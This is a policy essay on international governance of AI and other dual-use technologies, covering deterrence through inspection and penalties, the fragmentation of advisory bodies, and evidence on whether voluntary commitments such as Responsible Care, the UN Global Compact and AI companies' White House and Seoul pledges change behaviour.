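If an inspector catches half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than twice the gain from a breach to deter it. If the inspector catches one in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Deterrence therefore requires both detection and a penalty. Most convening platforms have no inspectors and can impose no penalty beyond embarrassment, so both the chance of detection and the penalty are small.

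An inspector of dual-use technology may mistake legitimate work for a breach. Let *q* be the probability that the inspector wrongly penalises a developer that has held back. That developer then faces an average penalty of *qs*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *s* > 1. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, the penalty must be greater than 10, compared with 2 if *q* is 0. If the inspector cannot tell legitimate work from a breach, *p* equals *q* and no penalty can satisfy the condition. Governments would then gain more from better inspection than from harsher penalties.

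Parties that deal with each other repeatedly may be able to sustain restraint without an outside enforcer. Each can hold back as long as the others do, and permanently stop holding back after a breach. Suppose mutual restraint earns a developer 1 each round, a breach earns it 2 once and nothing afterwards, and it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before. Permanent restraint is then worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, or 1/(1 − *d*), which is more than 2 if *d* is greater than one half. A forum can help by keeping the parties in contact and publicising breaches. But restraint lasts only if each party can see what the others are doing and cares enough about later rounds. A developer that expects one more training run to give it a permanent lead has little reason to care about those rounds.

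Reputation can also make restraint more attractive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rival companies became more interested in the practice once they heard this. If such a reputation is worth *r*, the original condition becomes *r* + *ps* > 1, so a large enough *r* could make a penalty unnecessary. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, though it is plausible for measures that demand fairly little of a company, such as admitting evaluators, and less plausible for a long delay to its main product. Amodei himself describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real" and proposes legislation in the same essay.

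### When a meeting is enough

Two laboratories that want to exchange test results have a much easier problem, because they only need to choose the same data format. If they do, each gets a payoff of 2; otherwise, each gets 0. Once they have agreed on a format, neither can gain by switching alone, so a meeting or a published standard is enough, without inspectors or penalties.

Two laboratories that want a common format may still argue about which one to use. If the first laboratory would get a payoff of 3 from sharing its own format and 2 from sharing the other's, it will push for its own, but it would rather accept the other format than have none in common. Some disputes over technical standards for quantum communication may follow this pattern.

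Much of what convening platforms do well is coordination, such as writing vocabularies and test methods. But a single project can require both coordination and restraint. DNA suppliers that want to agree on which sequences are dangerous mainly have a coordination problem. They need restraint to pay experts to investigate orders and to turn customers away, because a supplier that does neither saves money. Companies could therefore make progress on a common definition and still ship suspicious orders, as most of the industry consortium members tested in one audit did.

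### The case for staying advisory

Defenders of convening platforms can reply that their advisory status is deliberate, because it attracts more participants and lets them speak more freely. A recent American agreement supports the point about participation. On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the heads of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. The companies promised internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, but Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Getting the same companies to accept legal penalties would probably have taken much longer.

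The drawback is that companies may sign because the terms require them to change so little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. Wide participation is most valuable when a body needs information from everyone or wants a common standard, and less valuable when it seeks restraint from participants who joined on the understanding that none would be required.

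A stronger argument for keeping convening bodies advisory is that a company is unlikely to describe a narrow escape with a dangerous system to an official who can fine the company for it. In the 1970s, American pilots hesitated to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have been able to report in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

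NASA's reporting system, however, works alongside a regulator with full powers. Some body can still punish even if the need for candour is a reason to keep it separate from the one that receives reports of mistakes. Advisory status also does not guarantee candour. The plaintiffs in *Buist* based their case on voluntary public statements, and company lawyers will now have good reason to tell executives to say less at meetings about safety.

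Giving an organisation more power also carries a risk. Barnett and Finnemore warn that international bureaucracies can become obsessed with their own rules. An agency with the power to stop AI training could keep enforcing a threshold long after researchers had abandoned it. This is a reason to review the agency's powers regularly, though an advisory body can also keep repeating outdated advice.

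### Which obstacles could change

The need for state consent and the antitrust risk are matters of law. The consent rule is unlikely to change, but governments can work within it by agreeing in advance to accept majority decisions. The antitrust risk comes from national law, so one legislature can reduce it without waiting for other countries. An exemption would let rival companies discuss a slowdown and also write an enforceable penalty into their agreement, which they cannot do now because courts do not enforce contracts that break competition law. With such a penalty, *s* would no longer be close to zero.

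Security rivalry, consensus rules and dependence on funders are mainly political obstacles. Governments could introduce voting or compulsory contributions fairly easily if they wanted a stronger body, and they seldom do, which suggests that many don't want one. Rivalry is harder to change because better drafting cannot make governments trust each other. A serious accident, or an inspection method that exposed fewer secrets, might make them more willing to accept binding rules. The fear that rules will become outdated is a practical problem, which treaties with provisions for quick amendment already partly address.

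The nearest opportunity in the United States is to turn the September accord into law. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering binding regulation based on the accord, although Fortune had reported earlier that month that President Trump rejected calls to regulate. A statute could impose penalties on American developers and would remove most of their antitrust problem. It would not apply to Chinese developers unless they did business in the United States, so restraint on both sides would still require an agreement between the two governments.

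## What fragmentation means and what it does

Even a single convening body would face the obstacles that keep such bodies advisory. Many writers nonetheless treat the number of bodies as a problem in itself, which they usually call "fragmentation".

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define fragmentation as a patchwork of international institutions that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Fragmentation is a matter of degree. Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, describe the opposite extreme, where every relevant country follows the same rules, takes part in the same decisions and accepts the same core commitments, but they found it hard to identify a real example.

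### Gaps, conflicts and divided tasks

A gap is the absence of a rule, and it can exist under a single institution. For example, almost every state belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention still has no procedure for inspecting laboratories.

Two sets of rules conflict when they encourage incompatible outcomes. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. The protocol worked against efforts to limit climate change until its parties agreed on the Kigali Amendment almost three decades later.

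Mere plurality means that several bodies work in one field but divide the tasks. The Australia Group lists dangerous pathogens for export control, and IBBIS helps companies screen DNA orders. The two do not compete, and IBBIS's software even uses international control lists.

Biermann and colleagues grade fragmentation by how closely institutions are linked, whether their core norms conflict and whether the major states support the same institutions. The ozone agreements are mildly fragmented. When the article appeared, fewer states had joined the later amendments than the original protocol, but one framework governed them all. Climate policy was in the middle, because the United States had joined the main convention but not the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits. The rules on plant genes are severely fragmented, because two major treaties embody different ideas about ownership.

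### The regime complex

Political scientists took the term "regime complex" from a study of the rules on plant genetic resources. For most of history anyone could take and use seeds and plant extracts. Biotechnology made plant genes much more valuable in the 1970s and 1980s, and companies and governments began to claim ownership. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) found the resulting international rules spread across five institutions: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of gene banks, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological Diversity. They define a regime complex as an "array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that governs one issue. A decision in one institution does not automatically override one made in another.

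*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor 2010, a draft of an article published in 2011) places regime complexes midway between a single integrated system and a set of unconnected bodies. The parts of a regime complex have some links to one another but no overall design.

Both studies deal largely with treaties, so their findings may not fully apply to convening platforms. A state bound by two treaties can find that obeying one means breaching the other, but declarations create no duties and so cannot conflict in this way. Fragmentation among advisory bodies therefore does harm mainly by spreading attention, expertise and money too thinly, and by making it easy to leave.

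### How fragmentation can weaken an advisory body

Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give the result one wants. A government can do this by moving an issue to another institution, abandoning a body, founding a new one or playing several off against each other. A clear sign of forum shopping is when a state resists a proposal in one body while promoting its own version in another where the membership or the bargaining suits it better.

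In a case that Raustiala and Victor document, developing countries used the FAO, which they dominated, to declare all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind in 1983. The United States sought intellectual property rights over improved plants in the trade talks that created the WTO, where it could offer access to its market in return, and it got much of what it wanted. Developing countries meanwhile took their demand for a share of the profits to the biodiversity talks. Broadly the same states joined both agreements, but trade ministries led on one and environment ministries on the other, and the texts partly undercut each other.

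The AI examples are weaker. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and talks moved to the OECD after the United States vetoed the idea at the G7. Cihon and colleagues also noted that leading AI companies sat on the OECD's expert group but seemed to give UN meetings less priority. This is consistent with forum shopping, though the companies may just go where they expect officials to listen. Advisory bodies are particularly vulnerable to forum shopping because members give up very little by leaving.

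Duplicated work is hard to establish because two bodies may study the same question for different audiences or usefully check each other's results. It is wasteful when both pay for the same answer and neither uses the other's. The two UN processes on cyber operations come close to this, since both mostly restated the voluntary norms of 2015. In AI, Cihon and colleagues point out that each organisation must hire its own machine learning specialists, who are scarce.

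Every additional forum also requires travel, reporting and staff time from its participants. Suppose a small state has two AI specialists who can each spend eight weeks a year at meetings. They can cover four bodies that each meet for four weeks, but the state would have to skip a fifth or send a diplomat who reads from a brief. Attendance lists would show this problem if small states sent fewer specialists as the number of meetings grew. Large states and companies gain influence because they can send someone to every meeting.

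A body can have a small budget for reasons other than fragmentation. The gene synthesis consortium, for example, had no full-time employees in 2024, but fragmentation caused this only if other bodies received money that would otherwise have gone to the consortium.

Rival standards do harm when a company that has met one must redo the work for another, or when it can choose the laxest. DNA suppliers could have done the latter in 2009, until critics defeated the cheaper automatic check. Rival standards can also be reconciled. *Bridging frameworks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, compares EU instruments with the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which AI developers voluntarily report how they manage risks, and treats them as complementary. If a developer can reuse most of its voluntary report to meet EU requirements, following both adds little work.

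### What the mapping studies found

Cihon and colleagues suggested monitoring whether AI governance bodies' rules and principles contradict each other, whether the bodies take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. Researchers have since mapped parts of the field, but none has measured all three.

In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding of Cambridge analysed 714 policy documents published between 2016 and March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the WTO and 63 from the UN. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the themes by hand and mapped the connections between them. They found that the four organisations' approaches complemented one another more than they conflicted, without any formal coordination. They recommend that governments build on this in fields such as health, farming and environmental monitoring,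 where security concerns are smaller.

This is useful evidence against the idea that international bodies are issuing contradictory AI rules, but it is less informative about whether fragmentation does harm. Four organisations that deal with defence, trade, economic policy and general diplomacy are likely to emphasise different things. Their texts are also often broad, and Raustiala and Victor found that negotiators choose broad wording to cover up disagreements. Turobov and colleagues quote a UN document calling for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human involvement, whereas NATO's strategy is about adopting AI responsibly in allied forces. A government could follow both, but the difference would matter a great deal in treaty talks. The study also did not examine budgets, attendance or whether anyone moved an issue between forums, and half of its documents came from one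 organisation.

Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft published jointly with Microsoft, sets out a different approach, which Brookings discusses in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026). The approach has three tools. The "Stack" sorts documents by level of detail, with international declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and technical standards at the bottom. The "Map" uses these levels as rows and subjects, such as transparency, as columns. An empty cell suggests a gap, and a crowded cell suggests possible duplication. "Anchors and Hooks" traces which documents build on which others, so that a drafter can extend an existing text instead of starting afresh.

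The tools help people see where to look for fragmentation, but they do not measure it. Two standards in one cell may conflict, repeat each other or cover different products, and someone has to read them to find out. Partnership on AI acknowledges that its map is far from exhaustive. Microsoft, which sells AI in many countries, has a commercial interest in compatible rules, although smaller companies would probably benefit too.

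In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps by sorting more than 950 laws, standards and other documents by the risks and industries they cover. A summary of the same name from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that took part, lists risks from several AI systems interacting among the least covered. Public administration, scientific research and national security were the best-covered sectors. However, a count of documents cannot show how well they work, since a single strict law may protect people better than fifty guidelines.

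### What several bodies can do that one cannot

Keohane and Victor defend regime complexes partly by pointing to the faults of a monopoly. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a single scheme issued credits for emission cuts in developing countries. They cite studies suggesting that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts, and report that politicised decision-making made the scheme very hard to repair. They favoured letting governments set rival rules and compete on quality. Because competition can also reward the laxest supplier, as it does in DNA synthesis, they proposed making buyers liable for bad credits.

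Having several institutions also gives states a backup when one is blocked. After Russia obstructed the Wassenaar Arrangement, other members could turn to coordinated national controls. In the UN climate talks, by contrast, oil exporters used the unanimity requirement to block the adoption of voting rules for years.

Small groups can often act sooner than large ones. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of group size, because the later round covered many more subjects.

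A group of countries that moves first may still achieve little. The Bush administration created the Asia-Pacific Partnership on climate technology with five other countries, including China and India. Cihon and colleagues report a claim that it helped by securing voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Keohane and Victor are more critical. They say few people found the administration's offers credible because parts of it remained hostile to climate policy. A club can also entrench its members' advantage. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews proposals for technologically advanced states to control access to AI hardware and notes that these proposals risk widening global inequality.

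Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues conclude that moderate fragmentation has significant drawbacks and benefits, while a high degree of fragmentation is likely to reduce performance. They mainly use climate policy as their example, so the level at which the drawbacks outweigh the benefits could be quite different for AI.

### One central AI body or many

Cihon and colleagues draw on the history of other fields to weigh six considerations in deciding whether to centralise AI governance. They define centralisation as putting the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues under one global institution, which need not cover every use of AI.

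| Consideration | What it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of colliding with the WTO |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain delegations |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | Kyoto took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
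| Forum shopping | Either | Rich states moved intellectual property to the WTO; campaigners moved landmines to a new treaty |
| Policy coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements grew together into the WTO, but over decades |

Fragmentation also has mixed effects on lobbying. A single body is cheaper for companies to capture because they have only one target, but when there are a dozen, only the richest companies can afford to lobby them all.

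Cihon and colleagues argue that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be better than the present arrangement, but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would block better efforts and be hard to replace. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies organise themselves before taking that risk. This was sensible advice in 2020, but it gives governments little help in deciding when they have watched long enough.

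The WTO has political power largely because its members accepted binding rules and compulsory dispute settlement. Merging several advisory forums would therefore create an organisation with more staff and a clearer agenda, but no more legal power than the forums had. The merged organisation might have more expert authority if governments stopped choosing whichever panel gave the most convenient advice.

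### Cause or symptom

Scholars have studied the effects of fragmentation more often than its causes. In *Governance Fragmentation*, Biermann, van Driel and colleagues reviewed studies from 2009 to 2018 and found that scholars most often treated fragmentation as a possible cause of good or bad performance, and that few had tried to quantify it.

Keohane and Victor expect a comprehensive system when nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things across an issue. When interests diverge, each group builds an institution that suits it, and major states may prefer the resulting patchwork to any single system they could realistically get. Cihon and colleagues raise the same possibility for AI, where the problem "may not be structural, but geopolitical". On this view, disagreement among states causes both fragmentation and weak authority, so reducing fragmentation would not fix the weak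 authority.

The Biological Weapons Convention supports this view, because it is a single treaty, yet disagreement among states has left it without inspectors. The plant case shows the reverse, since one of five overlapping institutions acquired strong binding rules while the others pursued different goals. Neither the number of bodies nor the overlap between them determines how much authority any one of them has.

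Fragmentation can still make matters worse, and it may outlast the disagreement that created it. Governments adapt their laws and budgets to the institutions they have built, as the EU did with Kyoto's targets, and become reluctant to start again. A government under pressure at home can also send an issue to a powerless forum and claim to be dealing with it.

Governments that already want the same thing, such as a common vocabulary for quantum computing, could gain quickly by merging committees or sharing staff. Consolidation would do much less to restrain weapons research or AI training, because states could still refuse inspectors under a single forum.

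## Whether non-binding commitments change behaviour

An unenforceable commitment may still be worth having if parties act on it. But a party can comply without changing its behaviour, as the EU may be doing with the AI convention.

### Compliance and effect

A party complies with a commitment when its conduct matches the text, but the commitment has an effect only if the party would have acted differently without it. Suppose a chemical company promises to cut its emissions by 10% and cuts them by 12%, as it would have done anyway because of equipment it had already ordered. It has complied, but the promise had no effect. A competitor promises a 30% cut and achieves 20%, when it would have achieved 5% without the promise. It has not complied, although its promise reduced its emissions by an extra 15 percentage points. Ranking the companies by whether they kept their promises would put the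 first ahead, even though only the second company's promise reduced emissions.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its promise, so researchers estimate it from companies that made no promise or from the same company's earlier conduct. The estimate goes wrong if companies that make promises differ from the rest in some other way that also affects their conduct (a selection problem).

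Parties also choose what they promise, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) pointed out in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were replying to scholars who observed that states keep most of their treaties although hardly anyone punishes a breach. Those scholars blamed most breaches on unclear wording, a lack of means, or social and economic change, and recommended advice, money and openness over punishment.

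A high rate of compliance may only mean that states promised little, since they prefer agreements they can manage. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, and finds equally few in both. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play.

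They call the missing measure "depth", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states begin with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by suspending the treaty for a time. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the reason for the limit is more general. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the penalty has to grow too.

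The historical evidence mostly fits. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement, allowed the number of weapons to rise by 50–70%, close to what both sides had planned. Most of the first cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, although its parties later tightened the limits considerably. Downs and colleagues note that governments accepted deeper trade commitments in the 1990s together with stronger enforcement. Under the old rules, either side in a dispute could veto a panel's findings, but at the WTO only a consensus of all members can block them.

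The START agreement seems to count against the argument that substantial commitments need enforcement, since it cut nuclear warheads by 40% with little provision for enforcement. Proponents of the argument reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say how many warheads it would have kept without the agreement.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. In October 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices in total. They had to run a programme for reducing waste, for instance, but could decide how much to reduce. Members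 graded their own progress, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry. Their data came from the toxic emissions reports that US manufacturers must file with the government, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

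The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same industry. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. Few firms joined or left during the period, so there was little data for this stricter test.

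The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Members of Responsible Care and many companies outside it could therefore truthfully report large cuts. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. One explanation is that the programme turned critics' attention towards the companies that had not joined. If so, Responsible Care did reduce pollution, but comparing members with non-members would not show it.

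Selection could bias the result in either direction. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The data also cover only toxic emissions, so members may have done better in other areas, such as worker safety.

The association then changed the programme. Yosie, defending it in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Outside checks on the wider programme followed in 2005. *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) cites a later study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members began to pollute less than non-members once the checks were in place.

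This evidence is unusually helpful because the industry and the programme stayed the same while the checking changed. It is not conclusive, since some of the dirtiest members may have left to avoid the auditors, which would lower the members' average pollution without making any plant cleaner. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on impartial compliance checks.

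### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact began in 2000. Companies join with a letter from their chief executive supporting its principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members must report their progress every year, but the Compact does not verify the reports. Until 2009 a company could go four years without filing one before the Compact removed it. The programme's leaders defended these low requirements, arguing that companies with serious problems should be able to join the discussion and learn from others.

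Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 large US companies from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which were members. They used analysts' ratings of each company's "strengths" and "concerns". Most of the strengths, such as a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, are cheap to achieve. The concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour controversies, which cost much more to fix. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns were related to a company's actual pollution but the strengths were not.

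After joining, members gained on average about 1.1 more strengths (policies) and 0.5 more concerns (problems) than non-members did over the same period.

Companies that joined already had more concerns than others, so comparing members with non-members would have been misleading. Berliner and Prakash instead measured how each company's ratings changed after it joined, and also matched each member with five companies of similar size and profits. As a further check, they used the number of other companies in the same sector that had joined to predict whether a company would join, assuming that imitation leads a company to join but does not itself change how much it pollutes. Concerns rose in every version of the analysis.

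The group of 42 members is small, and 83% of the companies in the sample had no recorded concerns. A company that expects a scandal has good reason to join beforehand, and matching companies on size and profits would not account for this. The imitation method fails if companies in a heavily criticised sector both join in large numbers and attract more complaints. The study is therefore strong evidence that joining did not improve these companies' conduct, but weaker evidence that it made their conduct worse.

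Some voluntary programmes succeed. Berliner and Prakash cite research on the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, whose members reduced toxic emissions by more than other firms did. The law already required those emissions to be public, so anyone could check whether a member had kept its word.

### Whether treaties do better

These disappointing results are not a good argument for binding rules, because binding rules do not reliably work either. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) tested whether treaties work and reported the result in their title, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Their finding challenges the common view, expressed in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, that treaties are "the strongest governance tool".

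In an article for Democracy Without Borders, the leader of a project to review evaluations of treaties says the work took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, then pooled the results of the 82 better studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects, while those in other fields mostly did not. Among the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make the less effective kinds of treaty work better. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend such mechanisms to policymakers.

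The success of trade treaties fits this finding, because they are almost always easier to enforce than treaties on health, labour or the environment, according to a passage quoted in *International trade and investment law*. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that human rights treaties lack the exchange of benefits that makes retaliation work in trade.

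Selection affects this synthesis too. Governments often sign trade agreements with countries they already expect to trade with more, which would make those treaties look more effective than they are. They may also accept enforcement mainly where they expect to comply, which would overstate its value. But if Downs and colleagues are right, states add enforcement to the most demanding treaties, where failure is most likely, and a simple comparison would then understate its value. The team did at least plan in advance to examine enforcement, which is among the comparisons listed in the protocol for a related review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

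The synthesis also does not settle how treaties compare with declarations and voluntary codes on the same subject. The poor average for treaties shows that making a commitment binding does not guarantee results, but soft law might have done worse.

### What AI companies promised the White House in 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including testing their models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

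Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies using what each had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

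Companies scored lowest on showing that they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. A high score can also overstate what companies did. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half the companies made no models of that kind and so had little or nothing to label.

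The scores measure disclosed compliance, so they are weak evidence that the commitments changed behaviour. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies would presumably have reported this anyway to sell their models. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be another case of the selection problem. They recommend that companies make more specific commitments and publicly explain six months later what they changed.

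Supporters valued the commitments mainly as a first step. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people told Transformer that the commitments were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers try out ideas. That is a fair defence, but it depends on someone later learning from what was tried.

### The Seoul commitments and the G7 reports

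The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more accepted later, are stricter as written. A company must decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below that level. It must also publish a framework explaining how it will do this, which the original signatories had until 10 February 2025 to do.

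METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai. The Midas Project, which tracked the original 16, gave none a grade above B− and failed six, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

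Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the promise made there cannot have caused them. The promise is more likely to have prompted the frameworks that companies such as Naver and G42 published afterwards, although customers or planned legislation may also have influenced them.

Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise to keep. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave low marks throughout. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. Their more serious criticism is that the wording is too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

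The G7's reporting framework for AI developers, launched in February 2025, has a similar weakness. In the first round, 24 organisations submitted reports, which reviewers found too general and inconsistent to compare or verify, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026). A second version, released in May 2026, improves on the first, but a company can still complete its report without naming any risks it faces or saying which precautions address them.

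### The accord of September 2026

The latest American promise is the White House accord on internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight. Three of its signatories, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already accepted the Seoul commitments on assessing risks and assigning responsibility for them. OpenAI had also given a US government institute access to its models for testing. For these companies, much of the accord appears to repeat earlier promises or describe existing practice.

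Two months is too short to judge the accord's effect. The external reviews are most likely to change behaviour, provided the reviewers are independent and can publish what they find. Under the timetable that Wang and colleagues suggest, the companies would report by the end of March 2027 on what they had changed.

### How the Financial Action Task Force makes advice costly to ignore

Some voluntary norms acquire force, a process known as hardening. The best example is probably the 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. Under these, which are not a treaty, countries should make laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations, either as FATF members or through regional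 partner bodies.

The FATF increases pressure on a country in stages. First, experts from other governments and international bodies examine the country's laws and how well they work in practice, and the FATF publishes the grades. A country with poor grades usually has a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF agrees an action plan with its government and adds the country to what is commonly called the grey list, which is updated three times a year. A country leaves the list after completing the plan and receiving a visit to confirm the changes. The FATF puts the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a black list and calls on all governments to take countermeasures.

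The grey list carries no formal penalty, and the FATF does not call for stricter checks on listed countries, but banks still respond to it. A bank in Frankfurt that handles payments for a bank in a listed country sees a greater risk of being fined for letting laundered money through, so it may demand more paperwork, raise its charges or close the account. Some of this is compulsory under EU law, which requires banks to check transactions more closely if they involve countries on the European Commission's own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's.

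In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Selection may bias this estimate too, since the FATF lists countries with weak institutions and investors may leave because of the same weaknesses. Kida and Paetzold controlled for many other causes but could not exclude all of them.

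Governments behave as though the list matters. Pakistan, listed in June 2018, passed several new laws and completed 34 required actions before the FATF removed it in October 2022. The pressure has clearly changed legislation, but its effect on money laundering is harder to establish. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that most remained much weaker at making those laws work.

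### How civil aviation standards gain force

The Chicago Convention of 1944, a binding treaty on civil aviation, lets states opt out of the detailed rules made under it. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts standards on matters such as pilot licensing and aircraft maintenance by a two-thirds vote. A state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard can keep its own practice, but it must by law notify ICAO of the difference.

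Another part of the convention discourages states from opting out. A state is obliged to recognise another's certificates for aircraft and crew only if they were issued under rules at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A country can therefore license pilots under weaker rules at home, but other countries may refuse to let them in.

The United States turned this into a regular procedure in 1992. Its aviation regulator, the FAA, assesses whether a foreign government supervises its airlines to ICAO's standards. If the government fails, its airlines may generally keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights as their own. The EU publishes a list of airlines it bans outright, which sometimes includes every airline from a country.

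The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add American routes while their competitors expanded, so their government's failings hurt even well-run airlines and gave them reason to press for reform. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored its rating that September. The sequence suggests that the downgrade worked, though a single case cannot show what Mexico would have done without it.

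### Copying norms into laws, grants and contracts

A legislature can also make a voluntary norm binding by writing it into a statute. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly include Seoul-style frameworks in their reporting requirements. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, required large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

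The company still writes its own framework, though, and this can weaken the law. A company that faces a fine for breaking its promises has good reason to make them easier to keep. A statute that enforces these promises therefore needs to set a minimum for what they contain. Otherwise, making them binding may raise compliance but reduce how much they require.
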